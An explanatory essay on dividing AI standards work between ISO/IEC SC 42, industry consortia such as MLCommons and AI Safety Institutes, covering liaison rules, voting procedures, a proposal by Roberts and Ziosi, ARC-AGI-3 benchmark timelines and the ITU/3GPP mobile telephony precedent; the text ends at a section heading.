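# How standards bodies, industry consortia and AI Safety Institutes can divide the work on AI standards

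## Who writes AI standards, and how a standard gets its force

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules or requirements for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and the gauge of railway track. In artificial intelligence (AI), they cover vocabulary, risk management, data quality, bias, and how a company should organise itself around the technology. Most are voluntary. Policymakers in the United States and elsewhere still look to them as guidance for developers on carrying out broad principles and laws, according to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a strategy from the US government's measurement and standards agency.

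Company-led groups and government institutes outside the traditional standards system now write much of the detailed guidance on how to test advanced AI. Their documents often function as standards without having that status, so some researchers want the traditional standards bodies to set general requirements and leave the detail to these groups and institutes.

### The organisations

A standards body, or standards-developing organisation (SDO), adopts documents by a formal consensus procedure. Two matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, while its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic technology. Since 2017 they have run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. The US body, the American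 National Standards Institute, also runs SC 42's secretariat. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, counts 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Companies have no vote, but their employees do much of the drafting as experts appointed by countries.

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which set out the two organisations' common procedures, list the costs of standards work as spending by national bodies, the Geneva offices (funded mainly by national dues), travel, and experts' time. Employers pay for their experts' time, so an organisation that cannot spare staff has little influence in practice.

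An industry consortium is a membership organisation, mostly of companies, that writes documents under its own rules, including whom to admit, how to vote and what to charge. A member company speaks for itself, without first having to persuade a national delegation. One example is MLCommons, which produces benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) for the performance and safety of AI systems.

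An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI and develops methods for doing so. NIST set up the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. These institutes have no voting members. Officials decide what to test and publish, and taxpayers fund the work, but the institutes do consult others. NIST created a consortium alongside its institute and discussed the draft of its 2024 plan with that consortium.

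### From proposal to publication

A national body that wants an international standard on testing language models for harmful output would follow the steps below. A single edition of the Directives has governed all of these steps since 5 October 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks; the chair can shorten it to 8 | Two-thirds of those voting, plus four or five members (depending on the committee's size) that commit experts |
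| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No set period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
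| Publication | Staff in Geneva correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. A committee can also study an immature subject as a "preliminary work item" for up to 24 months before anyone makes a formal proposal.

Every country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. The two thresholds together let a minority block a draft more easily than the two-thirds rule alone would. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted yes or no on an enquiry draft, and nobody else voted, 12 votes against would defeat it, even with 33 (73 per cent) in favour. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments do not count. A country that objects on political or ethical grounds therefore has to state its objection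 in technical terms.

The earlier stages require consensus, which is a looser test than a vote. The official definition is "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned, together with a process that tries to reconcile the arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether it exists and must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but the objector has no veto and can only appeal.

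Until October 2026, committees developed standards on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, which are the figures that Roberts and Ziosi use. ISO (2026) announced in a circular to its members that a single limit would replace these tracks. A project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months, or the Geneva office automatically cancels it. The office also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit. An international standard can have one extension of up to 12 months.

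The new rule is stricter about lateness, but it does not make the procedure much faster. The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time committees need to write drafts and respond to every comment, as they must. A committee that started a project when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and used its full 36 months would have reached its final vote in late 2025.

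Committees that need to publish quickly can issue a document that is less than a full standard. For subjects still under development, ISO has the "Technical Specification", which skips the enquiry stage and needs two-thirds approval in an eight-week ballot. Another option is a "Publicly Available Specification", which needs only a simple majority and lasts six years at most. Documents that an outside organisation has already written can go through a separate adoption procedure, the successor to the old fast track.

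### Getting into the room without a vote

Outside organisations take part through liaison, a formal status that lets them see a committee's documents and contribute to its work without voting. The ISO/IEC Directives define three categories of liaison. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that just want to stay informed, so only the other two matter for a partnership.

An organisation with Category A status takes part in the work of the whole committee. It receives the documents, attends meetings and can propose new standards. It can appoint experts to working groups, and those experts may lead a project or chair the group. The committee must treat the organisation's comments as it would a country's. Category C status admits an organisation to one working group, where its representatives can help write the text but cannot lead the project or chair the group. They cannot propose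 new work, and they can attend the committee's own meetings only as invited observers.

A category A liaison can do nearly everything a member can except vote, which gives it considerable influence because committees draft by consensus. To become a liaison, an organisation needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. It must be a non-profit with relevant expertise and its own process for consulting stakeholders and reaching consensus. For category A, it must also be a legal entity with membership open worldwide or across a broad region.

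In June 2026 ISO listed 26 category A liaisons and three category C liaisons for SC 42. Category A includes MLCommons, the European Commission, Consumers International, the World Trade Organization and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. The European Parliament is in category C. The list includes no AI Safety Institute, nor does it include the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of companies that develop the most advanced models.

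The eligibility rules probably explain much of the institutes' absence from the list. A single government's testing body has no international membership, which rules out category A, and under the Directives even a category C liaison organisation is expected to be multinational in its aims. The natural way for an institute to take part is to supply experts to its own country's delegation. Its absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in SC 42's work, but does mean that its methods reach the committee as one country's contribution, in competition with everyone else's.

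### Standards and specifications

People use "standard" and "specification" loosely, but the case for dividing the work depends on distinguishing them. Roberts and Ziosi use "standard" for a document that gives guidance on rules and processes, and "specification" for one that prescribes detailed technical requirements.

A standard might require a developer to test a language model for harmful output before release, record the results and act on them. A specification for the same job would set the test itself: 2,000 named prompts, the settings for running them, a method for deciding whether a reply is harmful, and a pass mark of no more than ten harmful replies. (The figures are invented.) Two developers could meet the standard with completely different tests, and nobody could compare their results. The specification makes results comparable, but it goes out of date quickly. Developers can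 tune their models to the known prompts, and newer systems that book flights or write code, rather than only answer questions, may cause kinds of harm that none of the prompts would reveal.

For an older technology, one layer is often enough. If a standard gives the dimensions and strength of a shipping container, a manufacturer knows what to build and an inspector knows what to measure. Roberts and Ziosi argue that advanced AI is different, at least for now, because test methods change faster than standards bodies can write them down, and because some properties of a system show up only once people are using it. On their account, a benchmark from MLCommons could be used within an evaluation process that a standard lays out.

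NIST described a similar arrangement in 2024, listing benchmarks and datasets among the tools that organisations often need to implement a finished standard. It also sorted topics by how ready they were for standardisation. It placed methods and metrics for testing AI in the top tier, as urgent and ready, though some sub-topics needed more study. Datasets for testing were one tier down, among the topics that needed more scientific work. NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

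ISO's term "Technical Specification" can mislead. ISO uses it for documents on subjects that are still developing, and their contents may not be detailed enough to run as a test. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers sources of bias in AI systems, statistical measures of bias and ways to treat it. It does not deal specifically with large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to them.

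### Why some standards need outside pressure

Interoperability standards let products work together. Industry usually writes and adopts them voluntarily because they open up markets. A railway company that picks its own gauge, for example, cannot run trains on other companies' track, so it has good reason to agree on a common width.

An externality standard limits harm to other people, such as pollution from a factory that saves money by not cleaning up its smoke. Developers have a similar incentive to skip testing their models for harmful output. The developer pays for the tests and bears the delay, but most of the benefit goes to people who may never be its customers, and a competitor that skips the tests gets to market sooner. A developer might still test out of conscience or fear of scandal, but Roberts and Ziosi conclude that companies typically need a regulatory, reputational or commercial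 incentive before they adopt such standards.

AI has some interoperability standards, such as those for moving data and applications between cloud services, but demand for them has been comparatively low because one company's model mostly does not have to work with another's. Most standards work has aimed to make AI safer and more ethical, or to give companies one way to comply with the laws of several countries. Safety and ethics standards are externality standards, so however good they are, someone other than their writers has to press companies to follow them.

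### How a voluntary document acquires force

A standard gets its force most directly from law. A legislature can write a standard into a statute, which makes a voluntary text obligatory. Or it can set a goal in the statute and treat compliance with a standard as sufficient proof that a company has met it, while letting the company prove this in other ways. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. Either way, the government uses technical expertise it would otherwise have to build itself. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, also favours this arrangement in *AI governance and standards* (2025), arguing that national technical requirements raise the cost of selling across borders. But even the ICC accepts that a standard can explain how to meet a regulation but cannot extend it.

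Certification works without any law. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for "management systems", meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs. According to ICC, an organisation that adopts the standard must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well, and communicate clearly with partners and customers. High-risk systems must meet further requirements, including impact assessments and controls over design and development. An independent auditor can check all this, and the organisation can show the result to customers or regulators.

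An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation. A company can hold a certificate and still release a model that does badly on a test for harmful output, because the standard sets no such test and no pass mark. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe. But developers update language models constantly, so a certificate for one version might lose its value shortly after the auditor signs it, and some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it might be better to certify the organisation. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys among the companies beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, but describe it as an exception among international AI standards, most of which few companies have taken up.

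A standard can also get its force from contracts, when a large customer makes compliance a condition of purchase. In some industries a few dominant buyers have changed the behaviour of whole supply chains this way; Roberts and Ziosi mention the "New Walmart Effect". They doubt that it will work as well for AI, where a handful of developers sell general-purpose models to customers in every sector and no single buyer has much leverage. Governments are large buyers, and the ICC wants them to cite standards in procurement instead of writing their own requirements. That would help smaller suppliers and also suit the ICC's larger members.

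Trade law puts some pressure on governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on these standards where they exist. The agreement applies to states, so a company doesn't break it by ignoring ISO standards. Article 2.4 also contains a broad exception that lets a country depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate policy objective. A government that thinks an ISO standard on AI risk is too weak to protect its citizens could write a stricter rule and defend it on that ground. According to Roberts and Ziosi, such broad exceptions lead to diverging standards in practice.

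The agreement still gives standards bodies an advantage that a consortium or government institute would find hard to match. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a "development dimension", which concerns the needs of developing countries. ISO/IEC present their Directives as a way of safeguarding these principles. A benchmark agreed among a group of companies, or a test method from one government's laboratory, may be technically better, but it would struggle to qualify on openness or consensus. A country that copied it into law would therefore have a weaker defence if a trading partner complained.

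## The proposal to divide the work, and the interviews behind it

Trade law gives a formal standard an advantage over a company group's benchmark, but that advantage matters little if the standard comes out late or lacks the detail developers need. In May 2025, Roberts and Ziosi proposed that standards bodies address both problems by leaving the most detailed technical work to faster organisations and forming partnerships with them. They based the proposal on interviews with people who write and use AI standards.

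### Fifty interviews about fairness

The two researchers conducted 50 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can ask follow-up questions. They asked about the current state of AI standards, whether those standards suit advanced AI, and whether standards bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps. Documents alone could not have answered these questions, because standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a standard, and nobody keeps a public record of which companies follow which standards.

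Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for the variety of their positions, not at random. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, some worked for rivals such as business consortia, and others came from governments and companies that use standards. The mix was meant to avoid hearing only from people with a stake in the answer; one interviewee remarked that "to some standards-makers, everything looks like a nail" for ISO to hammer. Choosing people this way helps to identify problems but is a poor way to measure how common they are, so the paper's reports that "many participants" doubted something are not an estimate of opinion among standards experts in general.

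All the interviews dealt with a single case, standards against harmful bias in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers have studied bias in computer systems since the 1990s, so this is one of the more mature issues in AI governance, but language models have made it harder. An auditor can check an older program that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject" by comparing the rates for men and women. But a language model writes text for any purpose, so its bias may appear as a stereotype in a story, worse answers in a minority language, or a preference for CVs with typically male names. Every product that another company builds on the model can inherit its bias.

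The paper does not present fairness as representative of AI issues in general, and standards for advanced AI could face different problems. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, would probably cause fewer disputes over values, but its writers might have to keep the questions secret, which is awkward for a standards body that circulates drafts to dozens of countries. An ISO research grant supported the study, which concludes that ISO should keep a central role. The study also recommends that ISO give up some of its ambitions, which a sponsor would be unlikely to want, so the funding is most relevant to the paper's case against replacing standards bodies altogether.

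### What the interviewees complained about

Most interviewees agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, and that the standards bodies had a good reputation with governments and industry. But few companies adopt the standards, partly because the incentives are weak and partly, interviewees said, because there is too much guidance to choose from. A developer can find documents from ISO and IEC, process standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, benchmarks from MLCommons, technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum and guidance from AI Safety Institutes. Some of these complement each other, but interviewees said they felt overwhelmed.

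Fairness also involves moral disagreements that a technical committee has trouble settling. A 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. This keeps the report technical, but it is little help to a developer whose model accurately reproduces an unfair pattern in society. National laws also differ. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. An employer that interviews 50 of every 100 male applicants would have to interview at least 40 of every 100 female applicants to meet this threshold. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Others thought standards bodies could still offer general technical guidance without taking an ethical position.

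SC 42's membership is broad, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But civil society groups, small companies and people from the Global South often lack the time to take part. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the work, and ISO's shortest development track used to last 18 months. Another said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Delegations from the Global South are smaller and often abstain.

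Large companies have a further advantage when each country has one vote, since they can place employees on several national committees and influence several votes. But interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from standards work, because they have no tradition of it and their products function without it.

The remaining complaint was that standards bodies work too slowly. A committee that works by consensus cannot easily standardise something its experts still dispute. Engineers have well-researched ways to reduce bias in systems that sort cases into categories, such as rebalancing the data, adjusting the training or correcting the output, but experts agree much less about systems that write text. Efforts to widen participation had slowed the work further, because many newcomers could not attend consistently and those who joined late reopened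 questions that the committee had nearly settled.

### The case for another layer

Roberts and Ziosi build on these complaints. They argue that laws and ethical principles are too general for a developer to follow directly, and that standards bodies have long turned them into usable rules for governments. For advanced AI, the resulting standards are still too general, because a developer also needs test methods, which change quickly. Standards bodies cannot write these in time, and hurrying would weaken the consensus procedure that gives their documents authority. Some consortia and AI Safety Institutes already have skilled staff who write test methods. They conclude that standards bodies should concentrate on general procedures and management practices, which auditors can certify, and look to those organisations for the detail.

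Roberts and Ziosi call the well-established problems "trailing-edge" and the new ones "leading-edge". Deciding who in a company is responsible for risk and what records it keeps is a trailing-edge problem, while measuring whether a new model's safeguards withstand a skilled attacker is a leading-edge one. A problem can presumably move from leading-edge to trailing-edge as methods become established. The paper cites the historians Murphy and Yates, who say ISO has been moving towards the trailing edge since the 1990s, so the proposal would take it further in that direction.

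The theory behind the partnership comes from *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017). Scholars had usually treated regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a target, the firm whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. The article adds an intermediary, which explains the rule, helps the target apply it or checks that the target has done so. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to monitor all food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors. Regulators use intermediaries for their expertise, independence, legitimacy and capacity to do practical work. An intermediary that sees a rule failing in practice can also tell the regulator, which can then revise the rule.

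The proposal would lengthen an existing chain of intermediaries. A government passes a law, ISO writes a general standard that helps companies comply with it, a consortium or institute writes a test that fits the standard, and a developer runs the test. A consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum has expertise and easy access to developers but little independence, because its members are the developers. A government institute is more independent, but Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the early institutes had no regulatory powers and needed companies' cooperation to see new models. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access may hesitate to publish a test that embarrasses one of them.

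ISO would have limited control over either kind of partner. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), distinguish two ways of governing through others. In delegation, a governing body grants authority to an agent and can take it back. In "orchestration", it enlists an organisation that has its own authority, and can influence that organisation only by offering or withdrawing inducements such as endorsement, money or staff. Real relationships fall between the two. A partnership between ISO and MLCommons would be close to orchestration, since MLCommons does not owe its standing to ISO. ISO could cite a benchmark or stop citing it, but could not order its owner to make the benchmark harder.

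Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives before settling on partnership: letting newer organisations replace the standards bodies, and making the standards bodies faster.

### Replacement, and the Internet precedent

Newer organisations have displaced ISO before. From the late 1970s, ISO developed Open Systems Interconnection, a family of network protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data. A rival family, TCP/IP, grew out of research funded by the US military, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) developed it further from 1986. The IETF had no national delegations, and any engineer could take part. Its documents were free, and its members put great weight on whether a proposal worked in real software. In 1990 the US government began requiring federal agencies to buy equipment that supported ISO's protocols, but TCP/IP was already running on a growing number of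 networks, and by the mid-1990s it had prevailed over ISO's protocols. Roberts and Ziosi, again following Murphy and Yates, attribute ISO's lack of success to the support that newer organisations such as the IETF enjoyed.

The parallel with AI is close on speed, since a small, technically skilled group wrote rules that people could use while a formal committee was still negotiating. Roberts and Ziosi nevertheless reject replacement, arguing that network protocols are interoperability standards and most AI standards are externality standards. Each network that adopted TCP/IP made it more useful to the next, so its use spread, and even a government purchasing rule could not stop it. A demanding safety test has no such effect. Companies left to themselves might well settle on a common AI test, but nothing in the Internet's history suggests that it would be strict.

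This reasoning shows that AI standards need outside pressure, but not that the pressure has to pass through ISO. A government could write an institute's test directly into its law, or a large public buyer could require a consortium's benchmark in its contracts. Roberts and Ziosi answer that standards bodies already act as intermediaries for governments and have certification processes in place, so replacing them would mean recreating these arrangements. The strength of this practical argument depends on how much regulators use the existing arrangements. A country that doesn't worry about trade disputes and has a capable institute of its own could do without ISO more easily than a small country that worries about them and has no such institute.

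The two kinds of standard are also harder to separate for AI than for factory smoke. A developer that sells in 30 countries would rather run one test than 30, so it has a commercial reason to want common methods even when the subject is safety. The Internet precedent may therefore apply to methods for measuring risk, and consortia could agree on those without much help. Companies have much less interest in agreeing how low the risk must be.

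### Making the standards bodies faster

ISO already has quicker procedures, including the "Technical Specification" and a route for adopting outside documents. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that using them more widely would be enough. They expect the resulting documents to still come out far more slowly than those from consortia and institutes, and they warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own texts approved. They think deeper reform would be very hard to carry out and could damage the procedures that make the standards bodies worth having.

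ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI models, illustrates the gap in speed. It consists of hundreds of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, but its history has unusually precise dates, and a test for dangerous abilities could become outdated in the same way. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the benchmark, launched it on 25 March 2026. At that time, humans scored 100 per cent and the best models scored 0.26 per cent.

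Suppose that, on the same day, a country had proposed an ISO standard built around ARC-AGI-3, and that the experts wrote and revised every draft overnight. Only the default voting and comment periods in the current Directives would then have taken any time. The table shows the timeline of this impossibly quick project alongside the best published scores.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | Stage of the imaginary ISO project |
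|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0.26% | Vote on the proposal opens |
| About 1 May | 0.43% | Vote on the proposal continues |
| 9 July | 7.78% | Countries comment on the committee draft |
| 24 July | 30.16% | Countries comment on the committee draft |
| 2 September | 99.95% (adapted setup); 62.7% (standard setup) | Enquiry vote |
| 17 November | 100% (adapted setup) | Final vote |

The final vote would close on 16 December 2026, a month after the perfect score. Under the 18- to 36-month tracks that ISO used until October 2026, the standard would have come out between September 2027 and March 2029. A Technical Specification would have been somewhat faster because it skips the enquiry stage. It could have passed its last ballot on 7 October, five weeks after the score passed 99 per cent, again assuming that drafting took no time.

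The figure for May comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the July scores and the highest scores for September and November come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best results in September were 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparing March's 0.26 per cent with November's 100 per cent therefore overstates the change in the models. But even on the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in little more than five months.

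Anyone who writes a test into a rule must account for this difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stressed that the same model got both September scores and that the software around it accounted for the gap. A standard that only required developers to report their ARC-AGI-3 score would let a company choose the more flattering one. A usable specification would have to specify the setup as well as the questions, and someone would have to revise it whenever developers found a new way to run their models.

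Test designers can also misjudge what will stay difficult. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models might still need many more moves than people even after they learned to solve the games. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. A committee that followed the best advice available in March might have written the mistaken expectation into its draft.

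Dividing the work would not stop tests from going out of date, but it would let one organisation replace a benchmark without asking 45 countries to vote again. ARC Prize does not answer to a committee of countries, yet its new benchmark was nearly exhausted within six months, and it is already considering what the next one should measure. A general requirement to test a model before release, and to record exactly how it was tested, would not have needed revision in those months.

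### Partnership

Passing the detail to others addresses the interviewees' complaint about speed better than their other complaints. It could reduce the number of overlapping documents, which would help adoption a little, but it gives a reluctant company no new reason to adopt any of them. It could also make participation harder, because a civil society group that cannot afford to follow SC 42 would also have to follow MLCommons, the Frontier Model Forum and the institutes of several countries, some of which may not let it in.

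Under the proposal, disputes over values would pass to the bodies that write the detailed tests. ISO could require developers to check that a model does not treat groups unfairly, and nearly every country could agree to that because it leaves the hard questions open. Whoever writes the test has to decide which groups and languages to include, and how large a gap between groups counts as a failure. The four-fifths rule, which the interviewee thought would break British law, sets a number of this kind. Organisations with the narrowest membership could therefore end up making the most contested choices. Roberts and Ziosi do not resolve this difficulty. One way round it would be for the test writer to publish results for each group and let each country set its own pass mark.

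Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal describe a related danger they call capture, in which one party in a regulatory system dominates another. A company that could not sway ISO directly might sway the consortium that writes the tests, especially if the company is a member or pays for the work. The consortium might in turn come to dominate ISO, because it understands the tests and ISO's committee does not. Having two bodies can also protect against capture if each monitors the other, but then the committee needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test.

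In 2025 Roberts and Ziosi found the existing links uneven. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal liaisons with SC 42, but relationships with the AI Safety Institutes appeared weak. ISO's liaison list of June 2026 shows no sign of change, as it still includes neither an institute nor the Frontier Model Forum, although MLCommons has since worked with the committee on AI testing. More than 70 other ISO and IEC committees can read SC 42's documents, including those for subjects as varied as lifts, microscopes and cinematography. The body on the list most like an institute is the European Commission. Araujo and colleagues treat its AI Office as playing a similar role, although the office also enforces the law.

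Outsiders cannot easily tell how many institutes take part through their national delegations instead, because the committees do not publish who drafts what. The liaison list reveals little. For example, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, is not on it. Yet its head of standardisation edits an SC 42 document on benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find a system's weaknesses) for language models, as well as a preliminary project on AI safety, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). His work also shows that SC 42 is still active at the leading edge, including on red-teaming methods, which the proposal would leave to others.

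The national route suits some institutes better than others. The American institute is part of NIST, which does standards work as one of its main jobs and now writes early drafts for standards bodies to take up. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the British institute worked on test methods and left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. A British test method therefore had to pass from one organisation to another before it reached a committee. A government institute also normally has access only to its own country's delegation, while a multinational company can have employees in several.

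Araujo and colleagues suggest pairing the institutes' speed and expertise with the legitimacy of international organisations, but they warn that this could slow the institutes down. Staff who have to answer comments from dozens of national bodies have less time to test new models. Formal ties therefore make most sense for methods that are already settled.

### The coordination gains, and how to check them

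Roberts and Ziosi expect partnerships to make the whole system of AI rules more orderly. Their interviews support the complaint that the present system is confusing, but cannot show that partnerships would make it less so, because few existed to study. Researchers could look for evidence of each predicted gain.

| Claimed gain | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less duplication | A committee cites a partner's test method and drops plans to write its own | Both publish methods for the same task |
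| Compatible rules | Regulators in several countries accept one set of test results | Developers still repeat the tests for each market |
| Less forum shopping | A developer that fails one test cannot meet the standard by passing an easier one | Companies pick whichever accepted test suits them |
| Clarity for adopters | Companies and public buyers come to rely on the same few documents | Companies still report feeling overwhelmed |

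Citation alone would be weak evidence of less duplication, because a committee can cite a benchmark and still write a competing one. Some duplication can also be useful. Araujo and colleagues point out that overlapping institutions can provide an extra line of defence, and two teams that design tests separately may catch dangers that either would have missed alone. Duplication is wasteful mainly when two committees negotiate over the same general text.

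A partnership could even make forum shopping worse. If an ISO standard requires "a suitable benchmark" and three organisations offer one, a developer can choose the most lenient and still claim to comply. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal discuss the same problem with auditors, where a firm can hire the one that is easiest to satisfy. To prevent this, the standard would have to name the acceptable tests or set minimum conditions for them, such as secret questions, a fixed setup and a date after which old results no longer count. Minimum conditions look like the better choice because tests change faster than standards, but somebody then has to judge whether a particular test meets them.

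Any of this would be hard to measure at first, because there is no public record of who follows which standard. A researcher could start with the reports that developers publish alongside new models, note which tests the developers used and how they set them up, and do the same again after a partnership began.

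## Mobile telephony: the ITU sets requirements and an industry partnership writes the specifications

Few partnerships of the proposed kind exist in AI, but mobile telephony has had one for more than 25 years. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are countries, sets out what each generation of mobile networks must be able to do. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where company engineers do most of the work, writes the specifications that manufacturers follow to build the equipment. Both organisations published many of their working documents on 5G, so readers can follow a single requirement from the ITU's draft to its final recommendation.

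### Who does what

The ITU's radio sector coordinates the use of radio spectrum between countries. Governments agree at its conferences which frequency bands to identify for mobile networks, and each government then licenses bands to domestic operators. For each new generation of mobile technology, the sector sets minimum performance requirements, invites proposals, asks outside groups to evaluate them and publishes a recommendation listing the technologies that passed.

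The ITU's role in managing radio spectrum gives it influence that ISO lacks. Every 5G proposal had to work in at least one of the bands identified for mobile networks. In its rules for submitting proposals, ITU (2017) noted that governments would try to make higher-frequency bands available in time for the first networks. Getting spectrum for a technology that the ITU had not approved would probably have been harder.

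3GPP began in December 1998 as an agreement between standards bodies. Seven are now "organisational partners": ETSI in Europe, ATIS in North America, CCSA in China, TTA in South Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. According to 3GPP, they set its general policy, decide which technical groups it has, approve funding and hear procedural appeals. Industry associations join as "market representation partners", which advise on market needs and help decide whether to admit new partners.

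The specifications come from companies, whose engineers bring technical proposals to the working groups. To join 3GPP, a company must first become a member of one of the seven standards bodies, according to 5G-ACIA's *About 3GPP*. Large companies can join more than once. A voting list from 3GPP (2021) includes AT&T under ATIS and a Belgian AT&T subsidiary under ETSI. Government bodies can also be members, and the same list includes the Australian Attorney-General's Department. An organisation that is not ready to join can become a guest for a limited time, with rights much like those of an ISO liaison, according to ETSI's *Membership of 3GPP*.

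3GPP's specifications become formal standards when the seven partners republish them. For example, ETSI's *Study on self evaluation towards IMT-2020 submission* (2024) is 3GPP's report 37.910 with ETSI's cover, legal notices and document number, 137 910. ATIS does the same for North America. European and Korean regulators can therefore cite standards from their own regions that have the same technical content.

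The ITU's recommendation, *Detailed specifications of the terrestrial radio interfaces of International Mobile Telecommunications-2020* (2021), gives an overview of each 5G technology and refers readers to the partners' standards for the detail. The ITU "generally" adopted this material "unchanged", and it leaves later changes and public consultation to the outside organisations. The ITU says it does this to avoid duplicating work and to keep to a tight schedule.

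### One requirement from start to finish

The ITU's best-known requirement for 5G was a peak download rate of 20 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), enough to transfer a five-gigabyte film in two seconds. The February 2017 draft of the ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G) defines this as the highest rate a single device could receive under ideal conditions, with no errors and all the usable radio capacity to itself. For ordinary use in a dense city, the draft requires only that 95 per cent of users get at least 100 megabits per second, 1/200 of the peak rate. It also states that the requirements do not describe how real networks would perform.

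| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | ITU | Invites proposals and evaluation groups |
| February 2017 | ITU | Drafts the 20 Gbit/s requirement |
| March 2017 | 3GPP | Opens a study to check its own technology against the requirements |
| November 2017 | ITU | Approves the final requirements |
| December 2017 | 3GPP | Approves its first 5G specifications, part of Release 15 |
| July 2019 | 3GPP and others | Deadline for proposals |
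| February 2020 | Evaluation groups | Deadline for reports |
| July 2020 | ITU | Publishes its decision on which proposals passed |
| February 2021 | ITU | Publishes the recommendation |

The ITU also specified how to calculate the peak rate. Its method multiplies the bandwidth by the spectral efficiency, which is the number of bits per second that each hertz can carry, and adds the results if a network combines several bands. The minimum efficiency was 30 bits per second per hertz, so a technology that only just met it would need about 667 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum to reach 20 Gbit/s.

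3GPP did better than the minimum. By its own calculation, which ETSI republished, 5G's new radio technology could carry up to 4.89 Gbit/s over a single 100 MHz channel, and could reach the required 20 Gbit/s with 409 MHz. With 16 channels combined, the result ranged from 18.1 to 171.2 Gbit/s, depending on the configuration. Only one configuration fell short of 20 Gbit/s, which was allowed because 3GPP only had to show that the technology could reach that rate. The highest rate would take 6,400 MHz of spectrum, more than six times the bandwidth that the ITU required systems to support.

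The requirement for latency, or delay, worked similarly. The ITU allowed 4 milliseconds for ordinary broadband and 1 millisecond for uses that need very fast and reliable connections, such as controlling machinery. Both limits applied to a small packet travelling one way over the radio link, with no other users on the network. 3GPP added up the processing time at each end, the wait for a transmission slot, the transmission itself and the average time spent resending data after errors. For downloads over paired frequencies, the total was between 0.23 and 2.43 milliseconds, so only some configurations met the stricter limit. An operator can therefore run a 5G network that never achieves a 1-millisecond delay.

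### The evaluation groups

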